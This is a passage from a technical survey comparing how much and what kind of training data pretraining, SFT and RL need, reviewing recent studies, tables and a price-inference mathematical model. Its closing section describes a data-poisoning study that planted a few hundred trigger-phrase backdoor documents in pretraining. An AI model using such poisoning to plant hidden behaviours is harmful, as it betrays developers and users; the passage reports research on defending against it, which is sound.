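More problems of one kind may not help with other kinds. Tan and colleagues' models, trained on maths, got better at other maths tests, from school level to competitions. They improved only slightly on programming and science, and the larger ones got worse at a type of logic puzzle. A developer who wants a generally capable model therefore needs varied problems, which makes the number of prompts a poor measure of an RL dataset.

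Developers can get variety by building environments, which are programs that produce tasks and check the answers. A simple one could generate the boiling-point problem for thousands of altitudes. It would never run out of prompts, but a model would soon learn the one calculation they all require, and then all the answers in each group would get the same reward. Developers therefore need many environments, not just many prompts from each. *ReSyn* (2026) describes how to create environments automatically. Each question comes with its own checking program, so nobody has to write a solution, and training uses questions from many environments.

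The reward can matter more than the number of prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts of different kinds. Some runs used a program or a small model that checked final answers, and others used a reward model trained on people's preferences. With maths problems and a checker, the model won 29.9 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation. Another group's version of the same base model, trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, won 30.3 percent. The model trained on 5,000 chat prompts with the reward model won 61.2 percent.

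Yin and colleagues then varied the number of chat prompts.

| Chat prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 71.6% | 58.5% |
| 1,000 | 34.8% | 76.4% | 83.5% |
| 3,000 | 46.4% | 78.6% | 80.5% |
| 5,000 | 61.2% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

Most of the gain in maths and all of the gain in programming came with the first 1,000 prompts, while conversation was still improving at 5,000. As with the single-problem runs, the maths gains may come from abilities the model already had. Conversation covers a wider range of requests, which may explain why more prompts kept helping.

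The comparison can't show that the extra prompts were responsible, though. Every run made 15 passes over its data, so the run with 5,000 prompts also had four times as many steps as the run with 1,000. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this. Repeating the 1,000 prompts for 60 steps would have separated the effect of more prompts from the effect of more steps. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. A Gemini model gave the version trained on 5,000 chat prompts a win rate of only 21.9 percent, but still ranked that version well above those trained with a checker.

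### Preference pairs as data

The count of 5,000 chat prompts excludes the many comparisons between answers used to train the reward model. Developers typically use far more comparisons than RL prompts. InstructGPT and Instella-MoE, for example, each used at least 150,000 comparisons.

The reward model's loss gives some idea of which pairs are useful. During training, each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of

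1 − σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

If the model scores the answers equally, the strength is 0.5. If it already scores the better answer two points higher, the strength is 0.12, and at five points it is less than 0.01. The model therefore soon learns almost nothing from a pair with an excellent answer and a terrible one, much as it learns nothing from a maths problem that it always solves.

Close pairs are more informative, but people also disagree about them more often. If a label is wrong and the model correctly prefers the other answer by two points, the strength is 0.88, so mistaken labels have some of the largest effects. Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gao and colleagues which found that very difficult pairs also hinder training when a developer trains the language model directly on comparisons, and that filtering them out is better. The most useful pairs are probably those that are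 hard for the model but that people can judge reliably.

### Counting prompts, answers and tokens

As with Rufus-Air, the number of prompts is a poor guide to how much text a run trains on. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), every run made two passes over the same 17,398 maths problems. The GRPO runs sampled 276,480 answers, while those using methods with one answer per prompt sampled 34,560, an eighth as many.

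| Run | Distinct prompts | Sampled answers | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, sail problem | 1 | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |
| *Automating Formal Verification* | about 1,900 | 200,000 | about 106 |
| Yin and colleagues, chat | 5,000 | 61,000 | 12 |
| *Residual Advantage*, GRPO | 17,398 | 276,000 | 16 |
| ScaleRL, longest run | about 52,000 | about 15 million | about 290 |

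Several of these figures are estimates made by multiplying batch size by the number of steps. The ScaleRL estimate assumes that its batch size of 2,048 is the number of answers, as in its other runs, and doesn't account for problems that the recipe drops during training. On that basis, the longest run used each problem about 18 times, within the range that Tan and colleagues found harmless.

The run on the sail problem used the fewest prompts in the table but sampled the second-most answers, more than the run on 1,209 problems had sampled by its best checkpoint. The difference between prompts and answers is just as large in tokens. If the answers in the longest ScaleRL run averaged 5,000 tokens, the model generated about 76 billion tokens in total, while the problems contained perhaps 10 million.

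## Experiments that place the same data at different stages

Most experiments on training data change the data within one stage. Using the same datasets at different stages more directly tests the common view that SFT depends on quality more than pretraining does. In the fullest experiment of this kind, a large, uneven collection of reasoning data worked better in pretraining, while a smaller, curated one worked better in SFT. However, the SFT runs on the curated collection probably used far more text than those on the larger one, so their advantage may not be due to quality alone.

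### Two datasets in pretraining and SFT

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, an NVIDIA-led study that later appeared at ICLR 2026. One model was trained only on general text, including some maths and code. For the others, reasoning data made up 20 percent of the tokens.

The large reasoning set contained 336 billion tokens of questions and answers in maths, code, science and general subjects. Its quality was uneven, and its answers averaged about 550 tokens. The small set, OpenThoughts, contained 1.2 million examples written by a strong teacher model, with answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens. Another model was trained on both sets.

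The team then fine-tuned every model on each kind of data. The table's SFT columns show averages over the three models that had already trained on reasoning data.

| Reasoning data | Average when used in pretraining | Average when used in SFT | Maths after SFT | Instruction following after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Small, curated | 55.0 | 45.0 | 58.7 | 43.6 |
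| Large, mixed | 64.1 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 54.6 |
| Both | 64.1 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 56.4 |

The large set gave an average score 9 points higher than the curated set when used in pretraining, but the curated set's average was 13 points higher when the two were used in SFT. These averages come from different tests. The tests after SFT included hard competition problems, where long reasoning helps a great deal, and an instruction-following test, where the curated set did 11 points worse. A developer who mainly wanted a model that follows instructions would have chosen the large set at both stages.

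Adding the curated set to the large one made no difference to the average score after pretraining. But after the team fine-tuned both models on the curated set, the model pretrained with it scored 51.0, compared with 46.7 for the model pretrained without it. Such delayed benefits are a reason not to judge pretraining data only by the base model's scores. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* offers a mathematical account of them.

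### How small was the small set?

The curated set is small compared with pretraining datasets, but it has 1,200 times as many examples as LIMA and, at 10,000 tokens per answer, at least 12 billion tokens.

Akter and colleagues report fine-tuning each model on 4.8 million examples. If that number applied to both datasets, the runs on the small, curated dataset processed about 48 billion answer tokens, roughly 18 times the 2.6 billion processed in the runs on the large one. The result is evidence for using long, detailed answers in SFT, but it can't show that SFT needs less data.

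The pretraining comparison has the opposite problem. Filling 20 percent of a trillion tokens takes 200 billion tokens, so the curated set had to repeat about 15 times, while the large set didn't repeat. Pretraining also used windows of 8,192 tokens, too short for the average curated answer. The large set's advantage may therefore come partly from having enough unrepeated text in a suitable format, not only from its greater diversity.

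Another experiment shows how much of the curated set's "quality" came from the length of its answers. The team kept only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2 percent of the large set, and used them to fine-tune the model that had already trained on the whole set.

| SFT data | Average | Maths | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full large set | 32.8 | 28.4 | 57.6 |
| Its longest answers | 42.7 | 61.0 | 39.9 |
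| Curated set | 46.7 | 60.8 | 46.8 |

Filtering answers by length alone achieved about 70 percent of the curated set's advantage overall, and all of its advantage in maths. The filter also raised the share of answers about maths, from 56 percent in the full set to three-quarters. Still, most of the gain did not require the careful curation that the label "high-quality" suggests.

### Doubling the SFT data

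Doubling the SFT data from the large set barely changed the average score, which rose from 32.8 to 33.0, but the maths score fell by 4.9 points. Akter and colleagues conclude that adding mixed-quality data at this stage is ineffective and can be harmful.

The average stayed flat because a 4.4-point gain in science and a small gain in code cancelled out the loss in maths. The model had already trained on about 200 billion tokens of this dataset in pretraining. Doubling the SFT run probably added fewer than 3 billion more, so it is not surprising that the model learned little from the extra tokens.

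Doubling the SFT data did help the model that had not been trained on reasoning data before SFT, raising its average to 34.0. The paper reports a gain of 7.4 points, but its baseline appears to be an average over several fine-tuning datasets. In their summary for NVIDIA's website, Akter and colleagues give 4.1 points, which matches the comparison with a single run on the curated data. Scores rose in all four categories, including by 5 points in maths. How much SFT data is useful therefore depends on what the model has already learned.

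Even after the doubling, this model scored 3.3 points lower than the weakest model with reasoning data in its pretraining. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that SFT can't make up for a weak foundation. But the other models had trained on 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and the doubling added perhaps 48 billion. A fair test of timing would give each model the same total amount of reasoning data.

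### Whether the early advantage lasts

The team also trained two of the models with RL after fine-tuning them on the curated set. The one pretrained on both reasoning sets averaged 56.7 percent on eight tests, and the one pretrained without reasoning data averaged 37.9 percent. Akter and colleagues describe the advantage as growing at every stage, but the scores on individual tests are more mixed. This table shows the lead, in percentage points, of the model pretrained on both sets.

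| Test | After pretraining | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| MATH500 | 25 | 21 | 15 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4 | 21 | 32 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 11 | 16 | 20 |

The weaker model partly caught up in maths, though on the easier test it had more room to improve. The gap in general knowledge grew mostly because the weaker model's MMLU score fell from 62 to 52 percent during SFT and then to 41 percent after RL. Different prompts may account for some of the first drop. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, this model scored only 16 percent after SFT, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. It probably failed to finish many answers or to give them in a form the grader could read.

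RL barely changed the stronger model's average over the eight tests, which was 56.9 percent before RL and 56.7 percent after it. The limit of 8,192 tokens in the RL stage may be part of the reason, since SFT had just taught the model to write answers that often exceeded it.

These experiments are strong evidence that including a lot of reasoning data in pretraining helps, and that long answers help in SFT. They are much weaker evidence that SFT needs less data, because the amount of text changed along with its quality.

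### Moving scarce data earlier

Other studies use smaller models but control the amount of data more carefully. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* divided a fixed amount of music text between pretraining and a later stage. In one version of the experiment, the later stage continued until the model stopped improving. The loss on music was almost the same however much of the text the model had seen in pretraining, but models with more early exposure still forgot less during subsequent training.

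*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, used the same data in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The team had three specialised datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. They mixed one of these into the 200 billion pretraining tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model and then fine-tuned on it as usual. When the dataset made up 5 percent of the pretraining tokens, it repeated about 33 times before fine-tuning began.

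Including the specialized data in pretraining as well as fine-tuning lowered the final loss on the specialized subject by only 0.8 to 2.0 percent. But pretraining without that data took 1.4 to 1.75 times as many tokens to reach the same result. On proofs, the model that saw the data in both stages beat a 3-billion-parameter model that saw it only in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did less damage to the general abilities of the model that had already seen the data in pretraining.

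Repetition did surprisingly little harm when the repeated data was mixed with general text. A model that had already seen the music set 33 times overfitted less in fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time. DatologyAI advises developers to add specialized data as early as possible, although in its own experiments very small datasets worked better when added later in pretraining.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) measures how much the training schedule changes the amount of data a model needs. The experiments trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, 4 million of which came from the target subject. Schedules were compared by data efficiency, where a new schedule is twice as efficient if the old one would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

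| Change to the schedule | Maths | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous learning-rate schedule instead of separate fine-tuning | 6.4× | 9.9× | 2.8× |
| Also mixing general text into the final stage | 1.9× | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| Also moving some target data earlier | 2.5× | 1.5× | 4.8× |

The last two rows are both measured relative to the first change. If the factors multiply, the best schedules needed 13 to 16 times less target data than ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the saving in maths and code came from training on the target data before the learning rate had dropped, which agrees with the experiments on mid-training schedules.

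Mixing general text into the final stage, known as replay, helped even though it made that stage's data less like the target data. Replay also helped a finished 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising its accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent. It no longer helped with code when three-quarters of the target data had already appeared in the first stage.

The models are small, and Kotha and Liang measured loss in most of the experiments. But a factor of 13 is large enough to matter for the common view. A statement such as "this stage needs 10,000 examples" is incomplete without the schedule.

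### SFT and RL on the same problems

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on models that answer questions about images. They drew both sets of training data from the same collection of diagrams, charts and geometry problems. For SFT, a Qwen model with 7 or 32 billion parameters wrote a worked answer to each problem. For RL, most of the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

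With 1,000 to 5,000 samples, SFT was consistently better than RL. Between 10,000 and 20,000, SFT levelled off or got slightly worse, while RL kept improving. SFT on 2,000 samples reached about the same accuracy as RL on 20,000, which at face value contradicts the idea that each stage needs less data than the one before.

However, an SFT sample includes a complete solution, often from a larger model, while an RL sample includes only the final answer. The length of training also changed with the amount of data. RL made two passes over its problems with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts problems, RL made only about eight updates on 2,000 problems, compared with 47 for SFT, and 78 updates on 20,000. RL may have needed more training rather than more problems, and it could have got that by repeating the same ones.

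In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by training every run until it stopped improving. They used a 1-billion-parameter language model and problems modelled on a grade-school maths test. When SFT had one solution per problem, RL usually reached higher accuracy than SFT on a single attempt, even though RL used no worked solutions. When SFT had an average of 23 solutions per problem, it did better than RL if the model was allowed 8 or 32 attempts, and SFT followed by RL was best on a single attempt.

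Which method needs less data therefore depends on the number of solutions and the length of training. Yu and colleagues found that it also depends on the model. The table shows average accuracy on four visual maths tests.

| Model | Before | SFT | RL (GRPO) | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% |
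| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

SFT was better for the three weaker models and RL for the strongest, probably because weak models solve too few problems for RL to work well. Starting RL from an SFT model helped the strongest model least, and with a second RL algorithm it didn't help that model at all. Yu and colleagues note that they tested only one family of models, mainly on maths.

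### How much pretraining RL needs

Bansal and colleagues applied RL to checkpoints saved throughout pretraining to see when it starts to work. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on the grade-school problems from about 2 to 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL when SFT had one solution per problem. But the early results were unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs. The pretraining text was also unusually favourable, since 20 percent of it was maths.

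RL alone was less effective on harder competition problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. Increasing the model from 1 to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain substantially, and RL then matched SFT. Sampling more answers per problem did not change the final result. In this case, the shortage was in pretraining data, so a larger RL run would not have fixed it.

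*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied chess and found that the best RL share for a 20-million-parameter model rises from 5 to 32 percent of compute. It used records of human games instead of ordinary text, which let the researchers train many models and check every move. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. After pretraining, SFT taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. RL then rewarded the model only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

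Pretraining loss predicted the results after RL very well. The rank correlation, where 1 means that one list puts the models in exactly the order implied by the other, strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased. The researchers summarise the relationship as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where R is the success rate after RL, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is the RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. The first term means that a lower pretraining loss gives a higher score at that reference amount. The second gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which was larger for models with more pretraining. The formula applies only while scores are still well below their ceiling.

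A model pretrained for longer therefore gained more from the same RL compute. As the total compute budget grows, the researchers estimate from the fitted formula that the best share of compute for RL rises from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for one with 680 million. Post-training drew on a fixed pool of 156,000 puzzles, so the study can't show whether a larger RL share would also require more puzzles.

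The chess models also help explain why RL improves the first attempt more reliably than the best of 16. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5 percent, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

The researchers repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly of maths. Checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to chess, although both tests were far smaller in scale than a frontier model.

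### Training without fixed stages

If data can move between stages, developers may not need sharp boundaries between them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one rule can cover pretraining, mid-training, SFT and some kinds of RL. In each case, training raises the probability of tokens in the training text, and a weight sets how much each token counts.

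Text from a web page has a weight of 1. In SFT, the answer has a weight of 1 and the question 0. In this version of RL, a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets 1 divided by the share of attempts that were correct. If two of eight attempts at the boiling-point problem are right, each correct answer gets a weight of 4. RL here amounts to fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with extra weight on answers to hard problems.

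A training schedule can be described by the share of each kind of text used at each moment. The usual stages are the special case in which one kind makes up 100 percent of the text at a time. Song and colleagues compared these separate stages with gradual mixtures, using a 124-million-parameter model, 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and a 510-million-token mid-training set of solved logic puzzles. The mixed runs introduced the puzzles during pretraining and kept some of them in the RL stage.

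The best mixed runs reached higher final accuracy than the best staged runs, including on puzzles larger than any in training. They also lost less of their general ability before RL. The two best mixed runs repeated the puzzle set two and four times during pretraining. Too much mid-training lowered the final accuracy of the staged runs. Before RL, one staged model was more accurate on the standard puzzles than any mixed model, so a developer choosing by that accuracy would have picked a model that finished below the best mixed runs.

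For a given amount of compute, staged training was more accurate than mixing at intermediate budgets but worse at the smallest and largest. It also often did better when the model had 16 tries. In a test with a larger model and ordinary mid-training text, mixing up to 5 percent of that text into RL on maths helped the model retain what it had learned but lowered its accuracy on coding. The models trained with the added text then learned more from later RL on coding.

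Bansal and colleagues tried a simpler combination, averaging the updates from SFT and RL in the same training step. With one solution per problem, this gave the best results of their methods when the model had 32 tries. SFT alone lowered scores on tests outside maths by 4 to 8 points, while the combined method largely preserved them.

Developers can also apply RL to the text normally used for pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) have a model read part of a document, reason about it and predict the next sentence. After a passage saying that air pressure falls with altitude, for example, the model might have to predict a sentence about water boiling at a lower temperature. Another model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the original sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has to write questions or answer keys, so the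 supply of prompts is potentially enormous.

This raised the AIME 2024 score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 20.6 to 27.2 percent, about as much as ordinary RL on maths problems did. Using both raised it to 29.9 percent. Before the comparison, the model had already had a short round of SFT, which it needed to follow the instructions. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of RL from the effect of seeing more text, some of which was high-quality maths questions and answers.

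With this method, a web page takes far more compute as an RL prompt than as bulk pretraining data. The model wrote eight answers for each missing sentence. If those answers averaged 1,000 tokens, a 25-token sentence would take about 400 times as much compute as in ordinary pretraining. Li and colleagues also filtered the data with both rules and a language model, but this adds little compute by comparison.

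Song and colleagues don't expect stages to disappear entirely, since adapting a finished model to a new task will still need separate training. They also found no mixture that was best for every purpose. But their results, like those on early exposure, make it hard to set a fixed quantity or quality of data for a stage based on its name alone.

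## A mathematical model of why fine-tuning and outcome training need different amounts

In the experiments by Akter and colleagues, a large mixed dataset worked best in pretraining and a smaller curated one in SFT. Adel Javanmard, Baharan Mirzasoleiman and Vahab Mirrokni try to derive this pattern mathematically, using a task simple enough to solve with algebra, in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, published in March 2026 and accepted at the ICML conference. Their model also predicts that training on final answers alone, which stands in for RL, needs more data than SFT. This contradicts the view that each stage needs less data than the one before.

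### Inferring hidden prices

The task resembles working out a shop's prices from its customers' baskets. The shop sells d goods at hidden prices, which form the weight vector w. A prompt lists the amount of each good in n baskets and the total cost of each basket, and the model has to infer w. The prices change with every prompt. The amounts are random numbers that average zero, so unlike real purchases, they can be negative.

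The training stages differ in how much the amount of each good varies between baskets. Four symbols describe these variances:

- Σ₀ is the variances in pretraining.
- Δ is the extra variance that some goods have in the final test.
- Σ = Σ₀ + Δ is the variances in the test.
- A is the variances in the fine-tuning data, which the developer can choose.

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) interprets each direction of variation as a skill. A direction in which the pretraining data hardly varies is then a skill that pretraining rarely exercised.

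The model is a small transformer with one simplified attention layer. It multiplies the amounts in each basket by the total cost and averages the results. For pears, the average is roughly their price times the variance in their amount, because the other goods cancel out. To recover the price, the model has to divide by that variance. For this it uses a fixed matrix G, learned in training, that holds a multiplier for each good, rather than measuring the variance in the prompt. If the prompts are long, pretraining sets each multiplier to about 1 divided by the good's pretraining variance.

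The model can also reason in several steps, applying G to the remaining error each time. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) showed in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer model can learn to improve its estimate this way, with each reasoning step acting as one step of gradient descent.

### What fine-tuning overwrites

In SFT, the model trains on B prompts, each with a correct series of estimates. Each estimate closes a fraction η of the remaining distance to the true prices, so the first step should give η times the true prices. Let the columns of a matrix Ω be the B true price vectors, and the columns of Φ be the averages that the model computes from the baskets. SFT then looks for a matrix G that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

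GΦ = ηΩ.

With few prompts, many matrices satisfy this equation. Training that starts from the pretrained matrix G₀ reaches the closest one:

G = ηΩΦ† + G₀(I − ΦΦ†).

Here Φ† is the pseudoinverse of Φ, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that may not have one, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Multiplying a vector by ΦΦ† keeps only the part that lies in the directions the new data covers, and multiplying it by I − ΦΦ† keeps the rest.

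The term ηΩΦ† comes entirely from the new data. The other term keeps the pretrained solution only in directions that the new data does not cover. If a direction appears in the fine-tuning data even slightly, training to completion replaces what the model had learned about it. With unlimited long prompts, the multiplier for a good with fine-tuning variance a becomes η/a, while a good with zero variance keeps its old multiplier.

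This explains why examples that the pretrained model finds hard can be so useful. The model has its largest multipliers for the goods that varied least in pretraining, so it makes its largest errors when those goods start to vary. Fine-tuning on those goods can remove a large error, while fine-tuning on familiar goods can at best leave a correct answer unchanged. But the hard examples help because the test requires those goods. Examples about a good that varied little in pretraining and doesn't vary in the test could be just as hard and still be useless.

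### A worked case with two goods

Suppose pears had a variance of 0.1 in pretraining and apples had a variance of 1. The pretrained multipliers are then 10 and 1. In the test, the variance of pears rises to 1.1, so the model's estimate of their price is 10 × 1.1 = 11 times the true price. The squared error is (1 − 11)² = 100 times the average squared price. The estimate for apples is still correct.

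Now suppose η is 0.2. The best fine-tuning variance for pears is 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22, which gives a multiplier of 0.91 and the correct price in the test. Ideally, the fine-tuning data would contain no variation in apples, but it may contain a small amount, r. The apple multiplier then becomes 0.2/r, and the error on apples is (1 − 0.2/r)².

| Fine-tuning data | Apple multiplier | Error on pears | Error on apples |
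|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| r = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 0.01 | 20 | 0 | 361 |
| r = 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| r = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 |

A tiny amount of apples does far more harm than a moderate amount, and an amount equal to η does no harm. The interference comes from a mismatch of scale, in which a tiny variance leads to a huge multiplier. In this example, fine-tuning makes the model worse overall only if r is above zero and below about 0.018.

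These errors also apply only when training runs to completion. Gradient descent learns fastest for the goods that vary most. With r at 0.01 and a well-chosen step size, the error on pears disappears after one update, while the apple multiplier moves only 1/484 of the way from 1 to 20. After 10 updates, the error on apples is about 0.15, compared with 361 at the end of training. Stopping early would therefore prevent almost all of the damage without removing any examples.

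### The best number of fine-tuning prompts

The paper's simulations use 400 dimensions, or goods, 200 of which have a variance of 0.1 in pretraining. The number of fine-tuning prompts ranges from 50 to 2,000, and each prompt contains 400, 800 or 1,200 baskets.

As the number of prompts grew, the error fell, rose to a sharp peak and fell again. The peak came when the number of prompts equaled the number of directions that the data covered, which was 200 when r was zero and 400 when the new data also varied in the familiar directions. That many prompts are just enough to determine G in those directions, with none to spare for averaging out chance differences between prompts. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same peak in ordinary regression when the number of samples equals the number of dimensions.

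When r was 0.01, even a very large number of prompts gave a higher error than the best small number. The theory, which uses an approximation for very large versions of the task, predicts that the best number of prompts is below the number of dimensions if r is small enough but not zero. Without interference, there is no such reason to keep the dataset small, provided its size is well past the peak.

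In the runs with interference and a small or moderate number of prompts, the error first fell and then rose as the prompts grew from 20 to 1,000 baskets. The errors are more extreme in the worked case than in the simulations because short prompts keep the multipliers moderate. With 400 baskets per prompt, for example, the pretrained multiplier for a rare good is about 1.5 instead of 10.

The peak also arises partly because the SFT solution includes almost no penalty on large changes to G. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) shows that a well-tuned penalty can remove such peaks in some linear models. "Small" here means fewer than 400 prompts for a task with 400 dimensions. A language model has no obvious equivalent of that number of dimensions, so a developer can't use this result to choose between a thousand examples and a million.

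### Training on final answers only

In outcome training, the loss depends only on the model's estimate after k reasoning steps. For a single good, let u be the share of the error that remains after each step:

u = 1 − multiplier × variance.

After k steps, the remaining share is uᵏ, so the loss is proportional to u²ᵏ. The gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the multiplier, is proportional to k × u²ᵏ⁻¹. The curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes, is roughly proportional to k² × u²ᵏ⁻². The table leaves out signs and the good's variance.

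| u | Gradient, 3 steps | Curvature, 3 steps | Gradient, 8 steps | Curvature, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 90,000 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ |

In the worked case, pears start with u at −10, so each reasoning step makes the error ten times larger. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so with three reasoning steps it must stay below about 0.00002. At that step size, a good with u at 0.5 barely improves. In SFT, the curvature doesn't depend on where training starts. With η at 0.2, it is at most about 2.8 in the same units, however many reasoning steps the examples contain.

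The steep loss is also why, according to the paper, outcome training should need more data. If a model has only just brought u below 1, an unusual prompt can push it back above 1, because the variance in an individual prompt differs by chance from the average. Further reasoning then makes the answer worse. Getting u safely below 1 in every direction takes many updates and a lot of varied data. This argument is based on the shape of the loss and supported by experiments, but the paper doesn't prove a minimum number of prompts.

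Outcome training is much easier if the model has already partly learned the skill. At the start, the size of u is about Δ divided by Σ₀. If the variance of pears in pretraining had been 2, u would have started at −0.5, and each reasoning step would have halved the error. The mathematical model therefore also gives a reason to pretrain on broad, balanced data, which leaves fewer skills with a large u.

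Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, reach a similar conclusion with actual policy gradients, the family of RL methods that includes GRPO. Their one-layer model has to follow a chain of links to its end, and only the final answer earns a reward. They prove that the model learns efficiently if enough of the training problems start near the end of the chain. If every problem starts far from the end, the model barely changes even after training for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

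They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations with 15 levels of difficulty. Training only on the hardest level gave 52.9 percent accuracy at that level, while training on a mixture of all 15 gave 96.2 percent. A mixture of only the ten easiest levels gave 91.6 percent. Training loss had levelled off in the run on the hardest problems, so insufficient training does not explain its low score. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* likewise found real gains from RL only when the training problems were difficult but within the model's reach.

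These results support the prediction about partly learned skills, but not the one about quantity. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from a reward at every step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, if the data covers the relevant situations well. This gives a reason to doubt that final answers inherently require much more data. If the gap in practice is larger than those factors, the excess probably comes from the training algorithms. The factors can still matter, because in their bound for final results, doubling the number of steps multiplies the examples required by eight.

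### How far the model applies to language models

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni also tested a larger, nonlinear network based on GPT-2, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. More SFT prompts lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, while outcome training kept improving with more prompts. Training with more reasoning steps made little difference in SFT but raised the test loss in outcome training.

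However, SFT ran for 100 steps and outcome training for 12,000, both with a batch size of 64. SFT therefore processed 6,400 prompts, so it could not complete one pass over any larger dataset. Outcome training processed 768,000, or 120 times as many. Finding out which method needs more data would require matching the number of updates or training both until they stopped improving.

The paper acknowledges that its version of RL is really a regression on the final answer. Training uses the size and direction of the error in each price, whereas RL on a maths problem may use only whether the answer was right. The mathematical model also leaves out sampling, so it can't represent a developer who collects thousands of different answers to one prompt. It therefore can't explain why RL on a single maths problem sometimes works about as well as RL on 1,209 problems.

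The task is also artificially difficult because the small transformer relies on one fixed matrix. If the totals are exact, ordinary algebra can recover the prices of 400 goods from 400 suitable baskets, whatever the variances were in pretraining. A larger network could learn to estimate the variances from the prompt, so it would need to overwrite less when they change.

The SFT result is probably more useful for explaining interference than for arguing that datasets should be small. Every SFT answer in the model is correct, so the "quality" of the data depends only on which directions it covers and how strongly. A developer can avoid the interference without keeping the dataset small, either by leaving familiar skills out completely or by including them at the right strength. Including them resembles replaying general text, which reduced the target data needed in Kotha and Liang's experiments.

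## What wrong examples and faulty rewards do at each stage

In the mathematical model by Javanmard and colleagues, fine-tuning can do damage even though every answer is correct. Real training data also contains wrong answers. Some errors do more harm in later stages than in earlier ones, which is a common argument for stricter standards in later stages. But a few hundred documents can change a model's behaviour even in pretraining, and RL tolerates many random mistakes but fails badly on some systematic ones.

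### Planted documents in pretraining

Ordinary junk text does large models surprisingly little harm, as Mohri and colleagues found when they added web pages with shuffled words to the training data. Text planted on purpose is more dangerous. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

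They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. To create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, they included 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text in which gibberish followed the trigger.

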